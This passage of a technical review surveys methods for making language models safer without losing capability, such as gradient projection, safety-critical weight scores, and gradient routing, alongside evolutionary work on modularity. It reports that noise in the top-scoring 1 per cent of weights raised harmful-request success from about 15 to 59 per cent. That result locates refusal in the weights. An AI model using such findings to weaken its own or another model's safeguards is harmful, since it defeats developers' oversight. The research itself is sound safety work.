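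K has far more columns than rows, because the texts contain many more tokens than each list has numbers. Niu and colleagues therefore work with KKᵀ, a smaller square matrix with the same null space. They calculate its eigenvectors, discard every one with an eigenvalue above 0.0005, and put the rest into a matrix Û. Each eigenvalue is the total squared strength of the general texts along its eigenvector, so the method keeps the directions in which general text has little strength. At each training step, they multiply the safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ, which removes any part of it outside those directions.

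The threshold is necessary because real text rarely leaves any direction unused. A matrix that takes in 4,096 numbers has no null space once the sample contains 4,096 independent inputs, even though the matrix has over 16 million weights. There is therefore less room to change the weights than their number suggests, and this method depends on general text using some directions very little.

### What the proof guarantees, and what the models lost

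If the null space were exact and the method covered every matrix that training changes, the model's output on the sampled texts would stay the same after any number of steps. The first changed matrix would produce the same output as before, so the next would receive the same input, and so on through the network. This result is stronger than that of the gradient rules described earlier, which hold only for small steps. However, the result does not extend to texts that use other directions, and the threshold makes it approximate. It also assumes plain gradient steps, because Adam's rescaling could push the update back out of the null space unless the program projected the rescaled step.

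Niu and colleagues prove that the projected safety gradient never points against the original one, so a small enough step cannot make the safety objective worse. But the step might not improve it either. If the whole safety gradient lay in directions that general text uses, the projection would reduce it to zero and the theorem would still hold. How much of the gradient remains after projection can only be measured experimentally.

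Niu and colleagues tested the method with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a separate safety classifier scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. They removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because it also pulls the model back towards that less safe starting point. The table gives their results on two safety tests and five of the seven capability tests.

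| Test | Llama-3 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench (%) | 7.50 → 0.18 | 13.83 → 0.50 |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | 34.15 → 16.81 | 41.88 → 19.54 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K (%) | 75.44 → 76.42 | 81.65 → 81.96 |
| Competition mathematics, MATH (%) | 27.55 → 27.10 | 74.80 → 75.05 |
| Olympiad problems, OlympiadBench (%) | 5.70 → 5.00 | 37.80 → 39.00 |
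| Coding, LiveCodeBench (%) | 13.37 → 13.43 | 24.07 → 24.05 |
| Following instructions, AlpacaEval (%) | 96.15 → 93.23 | 94.35 → 94.33 |

Qwen lost almost no skill, while Llama lost a little on the harder mathematics and nearly 3 points on AlpacaEval but did not get worse at coding. W-DOOR, a rival method that combines training on refusals with unlearning of harmful answers, made Qwen about as safe on HarmBench, at 0.51 per cent, but lowered its MATH score to 37.15. Two models can therefore be equally safe on a test after losing very different amounts of skill.

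The comparison with W-DOOR changes several things at once, so a test that changes only the restraint is more informative. Niu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with no restraint, with the usual drift penalty and with the projection. Without restraint, the models became safe but lost a good deal of capability, while the penalty preserved capability but gave up much of the safety. With the projection, the models were nearly as safe as those trained without restraint and nearly as capable as those trained with the penalty. The projection also moved the weights further than the other two, much as LoRA did in Mou and colleagues' experiments. A limit on how far the weights can move, such as the one Chen and colleagues analyse, would have ruled out some of these updates even though they did little harm.

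Some trade-off between safety and capability remained. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample of general texts from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their capability but became less safe, because a larger sample leaves fewer unused directions. A lower eigenvalue threshold had the same effect. In Young's terms, protecting more capabilities enlarges the capability subspace and so can only raise the tax rate. The method still greatly reduces how much capability is lost in making a model safer, at least for skills that resemble the sampled texts. As in the tests of SAVeR², the capability scores might not reflect an increase in needless refusals.

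### Protecting two gradients instead of every input

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a lighter method, orthogonal gradient projection. It calculates one gradient for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each from 200 examples, and removes from every safety step any component in the plane spanned by the two gradients. This excludes two directions from the whole weight space, whereas Niu and colleagues restrict each matrix separately. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training on safe answers raised the defence score against two strong jailbreaks from 44.8 to 90.5 but lowered IFEval from 64.3 to 57.3. With the projection, the scores were 87.4 and 63.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, the projection recovered less than a third of the loss on IFEval, and on Qwen it recovered almost none of the loss on AdvGLUE, a test of robustness to misleading wording.

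Protecting just two directions out of billions made such a difference on Qwen that much of the interference was probably concentrated in a few of them. These directions may not correspond to particular skills. When the researchers replaced both sets of examples with 200 school mathematics problems, the score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, still recovered from 0.8 to 3.4, about where it had started, even though mathematics problems contain few of those facts. The direction they protected may have represented something more general, such as a tendency to attempt an answer. That would fit the finding by Mou and colleagues that refusals were behind the very low MMLU scores.

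The guarantee holds only to first order, and the two gradients change as the weights move. The researchers recalculated the gradients every 30 steps during training on safe answers. When they calculated them only once, SimpleQA ended at 1.0, hardly better than the 0.8 without any projection, although knowledge scores on MMLU held up. A direction that protects a skill at the start of training may therefore fail to protect it later. The projection also removes the overlap between the gradients even when it would have helped the protected skills, whereas the SAVeR² correction described earlier acts only when the two gradients conflict.

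### Scoring weights by their effect on safety

Another approach leaves the gradients alone and decides which weights may change. It requires an estimate of how much each weight matters for safety, which Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, published in April, call its expected safety impact:

impact of weight i = |σᵢ × slope of safety with respect to weight i|

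Safety here is the average probability, estimated by a separate judge model, that an answer to a harmful prompt is safe. The slope measures how fast that average changes with the weight. The factor σᵢ, a standard deviation calculated from the model's existing weights, is a guess at how far the weight is likely to move. A weight with a slope of 2 and a σ of 0.01 scores 0.02, so it ranks below one with a slope of 0.5 and a σ of 0.1, which scores 0.05.

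The slope is hard to calculate because a model chooses whole words, so a tiny change in a weight either changes the word or does nothing. Qi and colleagues replace each chosen word with a weighted blend of possible words, which changes smoothly. They then match the model's vocabulary to the judge's so that the judge can take the blend as input, and calculate how each weight affects the judge's verdict.

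To test the scores, they added random noise to the highest-scoring 1 per cent of weights in Llama-3 8B. The success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench rose from 15.3 to 59.1 per cent. Noise in a random 1 per cent of the weights raised it only to 15.6 per cent, and noise in the weights picked out by the best of four earlier scoring methods raised it to 37.6 per cent. They counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the harmful request in full, so the damaged model must have kept enough skill to write the answers. The noise therefore weakened refusal more than general ability.

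In dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the high-scoring weights were mostly in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices, which determine what information an attention head passes on. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative blocks, or experts, the high-scoring weights were mostly in the experts of the later layers. Qi and colleagues calculated the scores with prompts from one collection and measured the damage on two others, so the weights mattered for more than the prompts used to find them. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that the regions identified by older methods changed with the questions, because two regions can differ in many of their weights and still both be important for refusal.

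### Updating or freezing the critical weights

Qi and colleagues used the scores to add safety to models that had no safety training. They trained only the top 1 per cent of weights, on 800 examples. In Llama-3 8B, this cut the HarmBench attack success rate from 41.2 to 5.2 per cent. Full fine-tuning cut it to 4.0 per cent, LoRA to 18.4, and training a random 1 per cent of weights to 32.7.

They also report that scores for mathematics, knowledge and coding stayed almost the same, while full fine-tuning lowered them. However, these scores are for the instruction-tuned versions of the models, and the safety gains are for the base versions. The results therefore make it likely that the safety gains come with little loss of capability, but they don't measure both in the same model.

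The scores can also help a developer add a skill without making a model less safe. Qi and colleagues took models that already refused harmful requests and trained only the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of their weights on a useful task. The table gives the results for Llama-3 8B after training on school mathematics.

| Weights trained | Mathematics accuracy (%) | HarmBench attacks that succeed (%) | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed (%) |
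|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 15.0 | 30.5 |
| Random 10 per cent | 77.8 | 26.1 | 47.1 |
| Lowest-scoring 10 per cent | 78.0 | 15.6 | 32.3 |

The model learned as much mathematics from the chosen weights as from the random ones, with a small fraction of the loss in safety. Results were similar on news classification and medical questions, and with two Qwen models. The increase on WildJailbreak reached 2 points in one case, although the loss of safety was within 1 per cent according to the abstract.

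Qi and colleagues describe the method as freezing the critical weights, but in this experiment they froze nine-tenths of the model. For these tasks, training the remaining tenth was enough to teach the model the skill with little effect on refusal. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that blocking the directions important for safety must hamper learning in general. The experiment does not establish that freezing only the top 1 per cent would be enough to protect refusal while the other weights changed.

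### Reconciling these results with the overlap

Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with one another and found that the main directions of safety updates overlap with those of other training. Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the original weights and found it nearly at right angles to the model's main patterns. These findings are compatible, because a LoRA safety update could avoid the strongest patterns of the original model and still share directions with whatever a company trains next.

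A careful update is also possible when subspaces overlap. In the two-weight network, the subspaces for the two behaviours overlap completely, yet a developer could improve one behaviour without changing the other. How a particular step affects each skill depends on the angle between the step and that skill's gradient, and two steps within one subspace can be at right angles.

The projection methods also need less information than filtering does. An engineer who filters the harm out of a finished update has to know which of its directions carry the harm. Niu and colleagues don't have to locate safety, because adding it with a projection only requires knowing what to leave alone, which can be found by giving the model ordinary mathematics, code and conversation. Applying the projection at every step also lets training adjust. If the projection blocks one way of making the model safer, the next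 gradient can lead to another, whereas a filter applied at the end can only remove parts of the finished update.

Ponkshe and colleagues' negative result thus does not undermine the methods that add safety with little loss of capability, because their filter was meant for a different task. The evidence that the loss is small is limited, however. It comes from models with at most 14 billion weights and includes none trained for long reasoning, the group in which Huang and colleagues found the largest losses. The usual tests also leave out persuasion, Young's main example of a skill that overlaps with harmful conduct.

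The disagreement is over whether safety occupies a region that later training can avoid. Qi and colleagues' experiment, which trained only the lowest-scoring tenth, is the most direct evidence here that it can, at least for a while and for harmless tasks. But the scores come from slopes at the model's starting weights, and the slopes in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* went out of date within a single run. The protection also depends on the cooperation of whoever does the training, because a company that adapts the model with an ordinary program and lets all the weights change gets no protection.

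## Why organisms evolve separate modules

Engineers who project gradients or freeze weights have to work with whatever coupling earlier training left in the network. Supporters of the third view think different training could have kept safety and capability separate. Evolution is a precedent, because it produces the coupling between an animal's traits, and some evolutionary histories produce parts that can change separately.

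*The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* describes simulations in which the best values of several traits kept shifting over many generations. New mutations came to have correlated effects on two traits when the traits' best values shifted together, but not when they shifted independently.

### Keeping a gene's effects within one function

*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) opens with an experiment on fruit flies. Experimenters switched on a gene named *eyeless* in tissues that do not normally form eyes, and eyes grew on the wings, legs and antennae, complete with corneas, pigment and receptors that responded to light. Switching on one gene thus produced eyes in new places without disturbing how the parts of each eye fitted together.

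Wagner and Altenberg use "modularity" to mean that a gene, even one that affects many traits, mainly affects traits that serve the same function. Toussaint's *Self-adaptive exploration in evolutionary search* illustrates the advantage. A cornea is useless without light receptors, so it helps if the two change together. The immune system's defences each help on their own, and they can improve faster if they change separately.

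Modularity matters more as an organism becomes more complex. Suppose a mutation improves one function and has an independent 50% chance of harming each of ten others. The chance that it harms none of them is 1 in 1,024. Wagner and Altenberg conclude that improvements can accumulate only if a gain in one part does not usually undo gains in the others.

They think most animal modules arose by *parcellation*, the loss of genetic effects that cross from one function to another. Suppose a change in the environment favours longer legs in a bird whose wings are already the best length. Selection now lengthens the legs while keeping wing length the same, so any gene variant that stops leg genes from affecting the wings is an advantage. If selection kept every trait the same, it would instead favour variants that suppress the effects of all mutations, both within and between functions.

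### How one gene can change another's effects

Parcellation requires genes that alter the effects of other genes, an interaction called epistasis. Suppose gene A affects a bird's legs and wings equally, and other genes affect only the wings. If gene A contributes a genetic variance of 1 to each trait and the other genes add 1 to the wings, the genetic correlation between legs and wings is 0.71, and leg length has an autonomy of 0.5. If a variant of gene B then reduces gene A's effect on the wings to a fifth of its original size, the correlation falls to 0.20 and the autonomy of leg length rises to 0.96.

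If gene effects added up, gene B could lengthen or shorten the wings but could not change what gene A does to them. In *Evolution of Development and Genetic Architecture*, Rice pictures a trait as the height of a landscape, with the underlying factors setting the position on it. When effects add up, the landscape is an even slope and each factor has the same effect everywhere. When factors interact, the landscape curves, so a population can move to a place where a given factor matters less. A neural network's weights also interact, since how much changing one weight affects a behaviour depends on the values of the others.

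In *Constraints Evolve*, Pavličev and Cheverud (2015) argue that pleiotropy seldom sets an absolute limit, because a gene's effects vary with the animal's other genes and its environment. The limit can seem absolute to biologists who treat those effects as fixed. Reading notes titled *pleiotropy & compensatory evolution* (2012) summarise supporting evidence from an earlier paper by Pavličev, Cheverud and two colleagues. The team studied places in the genome that alter the relationship between two traits, and found that interactions with other genes there typically affected only one of the two. Selection could act on such interactions to separate the traits.

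Separate modules may evolve slowly. Wagner and Altenberg present a simulation of 200 individuals with 100 interacting genes, in which selection pushed one trait and held another still. Mutations gradually had larger effects on the first trait and smaller effects on the second, but this took about 4,000 generations. In that time the first trait moved by about 14 standard deviations, so it changed much faster than the genetic system behind it.

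Modules may also evolve through the addition of new genes. Genomes gain genes at random and keep only some of them. Altenberg proposed that the genes kept tend to be those that improve the traits selection is changing and least disturb the traits it is holding constant, and simulations of this process produced modules. Wagner and Altenberg thought too little was known in 1996 to judge how plausible any of these explanations was. A later review, *Integrated phenotypes*, still calls for more theory and describes the existing simulations as hard to interpret.

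Biologists also disagree about how modular real genomes are. According to the reading notes *modularity* (2012), Wagner and Zhang argued in 2011 that each gene influences rather few traits and that the effects are strongly modular, while Hill and Zhang replied that other data show substantial pleiotropy.

### Goals that change one part at a time

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported a way to make modules evolve in a computer simulation. They began with logic circuits, which take in ones and zeros and return a one or a zero. In each generation the program scored a population of circuits on a task and made randomly altered copies of the better ones. When the task stayed the same, the circuits evolved to perform it, but their wiring was tangled.

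Kashtan and Alon then changed the task every 20 generations, replacing one or two pieces and keeping the rest. In one task, a circuit might have to determine whether exactly one of x and y is 1 *and* exactly one of z and w is 1. The next task might replace "and" with "or" and keep the two smaller questions. Under these modularly varying goals, the circuits evolved a module for each smaller question.

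A repeat of the experiment used small neural networks that took input from a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. The goal alternated between detecting a pattern on both sides and detecting one on at least one side. The networks evolved a module for each side and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs, so only the final part had to change when the goal did.

The usual measure of modularity is a score called Q. The program divides a network into candidate modules and calculates

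Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²]

L is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside a module, and d is the number of connection ends at that module's nodes. The first term is the share of connections that lie inside the module, and the second is the share expected if the same ends joined at random. The program searches for the division with the highest total across modules. Two triangles joined by a single connection score 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36. Six nodes that all connect to one another score 0, because no division puts more connections inside modules than expected at random. Kashtan and Alon rescaled Q by comparing it with the scores of random networks. Q depends only on which nodes are connected, so a connection that never carries a signal still affects the score.

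A small calculation shows why variation can eliminate tangled solutions. Suppose a network's output is ax + by, and the correct output is x. If y always equals x, any a and b that add up to 1 give the correct output, including 3 and −2. If y equals x in some cases and −x in others, only a = 1 and b = 0 work in every case. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) analyse a model of evolution under changing goals that is simple enough to solve exactly. They use it to explain how modules emerge and why evolution can be much faster under changing goals than under a constant one.

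When the goal stays constant, even a network that starts out modular quickly evolves connections that make it less modular but fitter, as Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) recall in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*. They also tested the theory that changing environments promote modularity, and found that bacterial species from more changeable environments had more modular metabolic networks. The theory predicts this correlation, but the correlation cannot establish the cause.

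### A cost on connections

Modules can also arise when the goal never changes. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, suspected that modules are a by-product of selection for less wiring. A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a long one delays the signal, so animals with less wiring have an advantage whether or not modules help them adapt later.

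They used an eight-pixel retina like Kashtan and Alon's. The task, which stayed constant, was to report whether both halves contained an object. They tested each network on all 256 possible patterns and measured its performance as the share it classified correctly. In one set of runs, they selected for performance alone. In the other, they also selected for low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, but counted it in only a quarter of comparisons so that performance mattered more. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks in the population. To measure adaptation, they moved networks with perfect scores to a new task, reporting whether either half contained an object, and also tried the reverse.

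| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with nodes that perfectly answer each half | 0% | 39% |
| Median patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

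Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, including non-modular ones, so selection for performance alone would not favor modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs included very few non-modular designs.

Several controls support this explanation. Replacing the penalty on connection length with a random number did not produce modules, and neither did making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. Penalizing the number of connections worked about as well as penalizing their length. Shuffling the positions of the inputs also made little difference. Modules therefore do not depend on related inputs being close together, although closeness may help in real animals, whose cells mostly signal to their neighbours.

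Modularity may not account for all of the difference in adaptation speed. The connection cost stayed in force after the task changed, and the networks that evolved under it had fewer connections to adjust. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that connection costs also produce hierarchy, with modules inside modules, and that hierarchy speeds up adaptation even after allowing for modularity.

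Other researchers have reproduced the main result in computer chips. According to *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), giving more weight to connection cost also made the chips' communication networks more modular. It is less clear that connection costs explain modules throughout biology, because some biological signals don't need a physical connection. Nerves take resources to build and maintain, but a signalling molecule can drift through a bacterium without any wiring.

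### A failed replication and other doubts

The evidence that changing goals produce modules is weaker. In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to replicate Kashtan and Alon's neural network experiment and got networks without separate modules under both constant and changing goals. Varying the mutation rate, the population size and the method of selection made no difference. The team called its conclusion tentative, because it had not copied the original selection method exactly and had not tried the logic circuits.

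The team suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals might favour a tangled network that happens to handle that one switch well. Many random goals built from the same parts would rule out such networks. In the project posts collected in Callum McDougall's *Selection Theorems* (2022), the team moved on to other matters, including how to measure modularity, and invited other researchers to repeat the logic circuit experiment with Kashtan's original code.

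Clune and colleagues had in effect already repeated the neural network experiment. Some of their runs had changing goals and no connection cost, and at the most favourable rates of change these networks became about as modular as those with a connection cost and a constant goal. The effect was weaker when the goal changed too slowly. Networks with both changing goals and a connection cost were the most modular. The 2022 failure therefore probably reflects some detail of the setup, but if the effect of changing goals depends on such details, it may not explain much of the modularity in nature.

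Other simulations also show mixed results. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that alternating targets did not make gene networks more modular under any of the settings tested, even when only half the genes had to change. *The variability of evolvability* reports that the pattern of selection alone could not predict whether populations would become better at adapting.

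Modules may also evolve because one genome has to produce several patterns of gene activity, as when a body makes skin and muscle from the same genes. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner (not the Wagner who wrote the 1996 paper) simulated networks of genes that had to keep an old pattern of activity while acquiring a new one. Modules evolved without a fluctuating goal, and they kept the old pattern from obstructing the new one. A follow-up, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, reports an average normalised modularity score of −0.16 for networks selected for one pattern and 2.46 after selection for a second. The increase was larger in networks with fewer connections.

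### Separation without modules

Traits can be independent even if they share all their genes. Reading notes titled *pleiotropy* (2011) summarise an argument by Pavličev and Thomas Hansen that independence requires only that the effects of shared genes cancel on average. Modules may even slow evolution by reducing the genetic variation available to each trait.

The two-weight network described earlier shows both points. When skill at equations was w₁ + w₂ and recognition of harmful requests was w₁ − w₂, a safety step left skill unchanged. In a modular version, skill would be w₁ and recognition would be w₂. The two behaviours would still be independent, but with the same step-size setting, a step to improve either one would improve it only half as much, because only one weight would contribute.

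The modular version is more robust. If later training can change only w₁, the two behaviours rise together in the shared version, while recognition doesn't change in the modular one. Changes in the slopes during training could also upset the cancellation. A developer who controls every update may be satisfied with cancellation, but one who releases a model for others to train has more reason to want modules.

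Modules help only if they match the changes that someone will later want to make. Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, argues that this match produces the benefits usually credited to modularity itself. For example, a network with separate modules for French and English would be no easier to make safe without affecting its skills.

### What training on one mixed dataset provides

Together, these theories suggest that separable parts develop only when weights interact, the task divides into subtasks, and some pressure favours keeping the parts separate. Neural networks meet the first condition, but it is much less certain that ordinary training on one large mixed dataset meets the other two.

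Pretraining has a fixed goal, to predict text well on average, so it does not supply changing goals in Kashtan and Alon's sense. Each step uses a different sample, but the samples come from the same mixture, so the network never adapts to one goal and then has to adjust when a single part of that goal changes. Developers do change the goal afterwards, when they train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but pretraining does not reward the network for being easy to change later.

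A mixed dataset can still provide the variation that eliminated tangled solutions in the calculation above, since examples with y = x and y = −x work as well together as in alternation. If both the hard and the easy requests in the data include harmful and harmless ones, training encourages the model to represent difficulty and harm separately. Narrow safety data may lack this variety. Training on DirectRefusal alone, with its short, fixed refusals, does not teach a model to refuse some questions but still reason at length about others.

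Of the conditions that favour the evolution of modules, mixed training best meets specialisation. One set of weights has to produce code for one prompt and a refusal for another, much as one genome has to produce both skin and muscle. But specialisation had a stronger effect on modularity in gene networks with few connections, and the weight matrices of a language model normally connect every input to every output.

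Ordinary training also lacks a penalty on connections like the one Clune and colleagues used. Many developers use weight decay, which penalises the squared size of each weight, but this can encourage sharing. A single weight of 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while two weights of 0.5 that together pass on the same signal incur only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Ordinary training doesn't penalise distance either, because a layer's neurons have no positions. Even an explicit penalty on connections may not work with every training method. Clune and colleagues mention that Jacobs and Jordan obtained more modular networks in 1992 by penalising long connections during learning, but that Bullinaria found in 2001 that the result did not hold with other learning algorithms.

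A language model's task may not divide as neatly as the retina task, in which the two halves can be processed separately. Li and colleagues point out that a model has to understand a request before it can decide whether to refuse. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that needed information from every pixel at once. Penalizing connections still made the networks more modular, but less so than when the two halves could be processed separately. In a language model, modularity may at most produce a separate mechanism for deciding whether to refuse, which would still rely on the same understanding of language as everything else the model does.

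Safety training may also be too brief to build such a mechanism. In Wagner and Altenberg's simulation, the trait changed long before the genetic system did. Gradient descent differs from evolution, so the number of generations does not translate into training steps, but the changes may happen in the same order. A short run of safety training can change how often a model refuses without reorganising the weights behind its skills.

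A developer who wants separate parts would therefore have to add the missing pressure toward modularity, or assign the parts in advance, as some researchers do when they train language models with removable parts. Pressure alone is unreliable, since even on a task that divides perfectly in two, 44 per cent of runs with a connection cost failed to separate the left and right inputs into different modules.

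## Networks trained to keep capabilities in separate parts

The most direct way to assign capabilities to parts of a network is to decide before training which texts may change which weights. Kashtan and Alon instead relied on changing goals to produce modules, and in 2026 Qi, Wu and colleagues scored the weights of finished models by their expected impact on safety. Suppressed knowledge usually comes back after a little fine-tuning, but an engineer who assigned the weights knows where a subject should be and can delete those weights instead.

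The main alternative is data filtering, which leaves dangerous texts out of training. Filtering is simple and hard to undo, but someone has to find all the dangerous texts. A developer who also wants a version for vetted biologists has to train a second model.

### Which texts may change which weights

Suppose a network's skill at virology is V = w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is an ordinary weight and w₂ is one the developer may later delete. The slope of V with respect to each weight is 1, so an ordinary training step of size 0.1 on a virology text raises each weight by 0.1 and V by 0.2. If the developer then deletes w₂, the network keeps the 0.1 of skill it gained through w₁.

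Gradient routing multiplies the slopes by a mask before the step. With a mask of 0 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, only w₂ rises, and deleting w₂ removes everything the network learned from the text. The network still uses both weights to process the text, because the mask affects only the update. V rises by 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the network learns virology more slowly.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with small demonstrations. In one, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redrew the pictures from those numbers. Pictures of 0 to 4 could update only the top 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only the bottom 16. A second network, given only the bottom 16 numbers, could redraw 5 to 9 but drew nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

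The method was cruder in a language model with 0.7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word parts related to virology to a small region of the network, then deleted the region. The deletion did a lot of unrelated damage at first, raising the model's loss on general text slightly more than its loss on virology. After brief training on general text to repair the model, and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology but only 0.03 above it on general text, so the model had lost some of its virology knowledge.

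### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a version called selective gradient masking. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the signals travelling backwards through the network during training, which also disturbed the updates to other weights. Shilov and colleagues compute all the slopes as usual, then set some of them to zero.

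Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Biology articles could update only these reserved weights. The researchers switched the reserved weights off for a random tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without those weights. The remaining articles updated all the weights, as in ordinary training. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

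They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance. A high figure is good for biology and bad for everything else, and a negative figure means the method did better than ordinary training.

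| Subject of the test articles | Gradient masking (%) | Weak filter (%) | Strict filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38 | 7 | 67 |
| Culture, geography, history | 5 | −10 | −15 |

The difference between 95 and 99 per cent amounts to a fivefold difference in equivalent training. The weakly filtered model knew as much biology as an ordinary model does after 5 per cent of its training, while the masked model knew only as much as an ordinary model does after 1 per cent. Masking also preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did.

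Shilov and colleagues estimate that the loss of general knowledge from masking is equivalent to losing 5 or 6 per cent of the training computation. The loss is larger relative to filtering, because the filtered models were trained on more of the other data in place of biology.

To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology. The masked and strictly filtered models each took 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's level, and the weakly filtered model took 325. A model that had learned biology and then gone through RMU, a standard unlearning method, took only 50. The masked model's small advantage over the weakly filtered one may reflect its weaker general performance, since the advantage disappeared in the later steps when the filtered model started with equally poor general knowledge.

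Masking was less successful at producing a good biology model from the same run. Even before the deletion, the full model was so weak at biology that an ordinary model could match it with 85 per cent less computation. Looser masks reduced that figure to 30 per cent but left more biology in the model after the deletion.

### One module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. A virology text runs through both the main network and the virology module, but it always updates the module and updates the main network only some of the time. During training on general text, a random module is occasionally switched on so that the main network learns to work with it present.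 After training, the developer can keep or delete each module separately.

Roland and colleagues score a model in each subject by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 0.6 means the model is as good as an ordinary one that is 60 per cent of the way through its training. The table gives scores for models with about 26 million weights, trained on children's stories. Four story topics had their own modules, and the last column shows the scores after the researchers tried to restore the removed topics by fine-tuning.

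| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered model plus LoRA for each topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Filtered model, fully fine-tuned for each topic | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

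GRAM used one training run to nearly match five separately filtered models. Scores for removed topics remain high because predicting a children's story mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English.

The main network's share of the updates from topic texts controls how strongly topics are separated. When it received none of these updates, general stories scored 0.90, kept topics 0.88 and removed topics 0.69. When it received all of them, the scores were 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Letting the main network learn from a topic improves the whole model but leaves more of that topic in place after deletion.

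The researchers then trained models on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models with 800 million weights, GRAM and the LoRA method both came close to matching filtering. A developer with complete labels may therefore not need gradient routing and could instead train the main network without the dangerous texts, then add each subject afterwards. However, GRAM's modules worked as well together as alone, while LoRA additions generally interfered with one another when several were used at once.

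Across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal became more thorough as the models grew. Filtering and LoRA showed the same trend, so it is weak evidence about modules specifically. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn facts that appear only in the specialised texts. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. They attribute the 5-billion-weight GRAM model's unexpectedly good performance at virology to a change in how the program combined gradients. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

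### Where unlabelled texts go

Gradient routing helps most clearly when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues hid half the labels from a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and the LoRA method treated the unlabelled texts as general text, and both scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM ran all its modules on the unlabelled texts and let those texts update the whole model, but it scored only 0.60 after the modules were removed. Its general score was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

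Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation absorption. Training on labelled texts builds useful features in the removable part, and those features then help the network predict similar unlabelled texts. This shrinks the prediction errors, so the rest of the network has less to learn. Nardo (2025) makes the same argument in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*: a model that can already draw on the removable part has no pressure to store the knowledge again elsewhere.

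Suppose that in the two-weight network, w₁ and w₂ start at zero, the correct value of V is 1, and each step is proportional to the remaining error. A labelled text moves only w₂, and an unlabelled text moves both. If half the texts have labels and the two kinds are evenly mixed, w₂ rises twice as fast as w₁, and training stops at w₁ = 1/3 and w₂ = 2/3. Deleting w₂ then leaves a third of the skill. Filtering out the labelled texts instead would leave all of it, because the network would learn V from the unlabelled ones.

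The order of training also matters. If the labelled texts come first, w₂ alone reaches 1, and training on the unlabelled texts then changes neither weight. If the unlabelled texts come first, both weights reach 1/2, and half the skill remains after the deletion. Nardo's "no pressure" claim therefore holds only once the removable part has learned the material.

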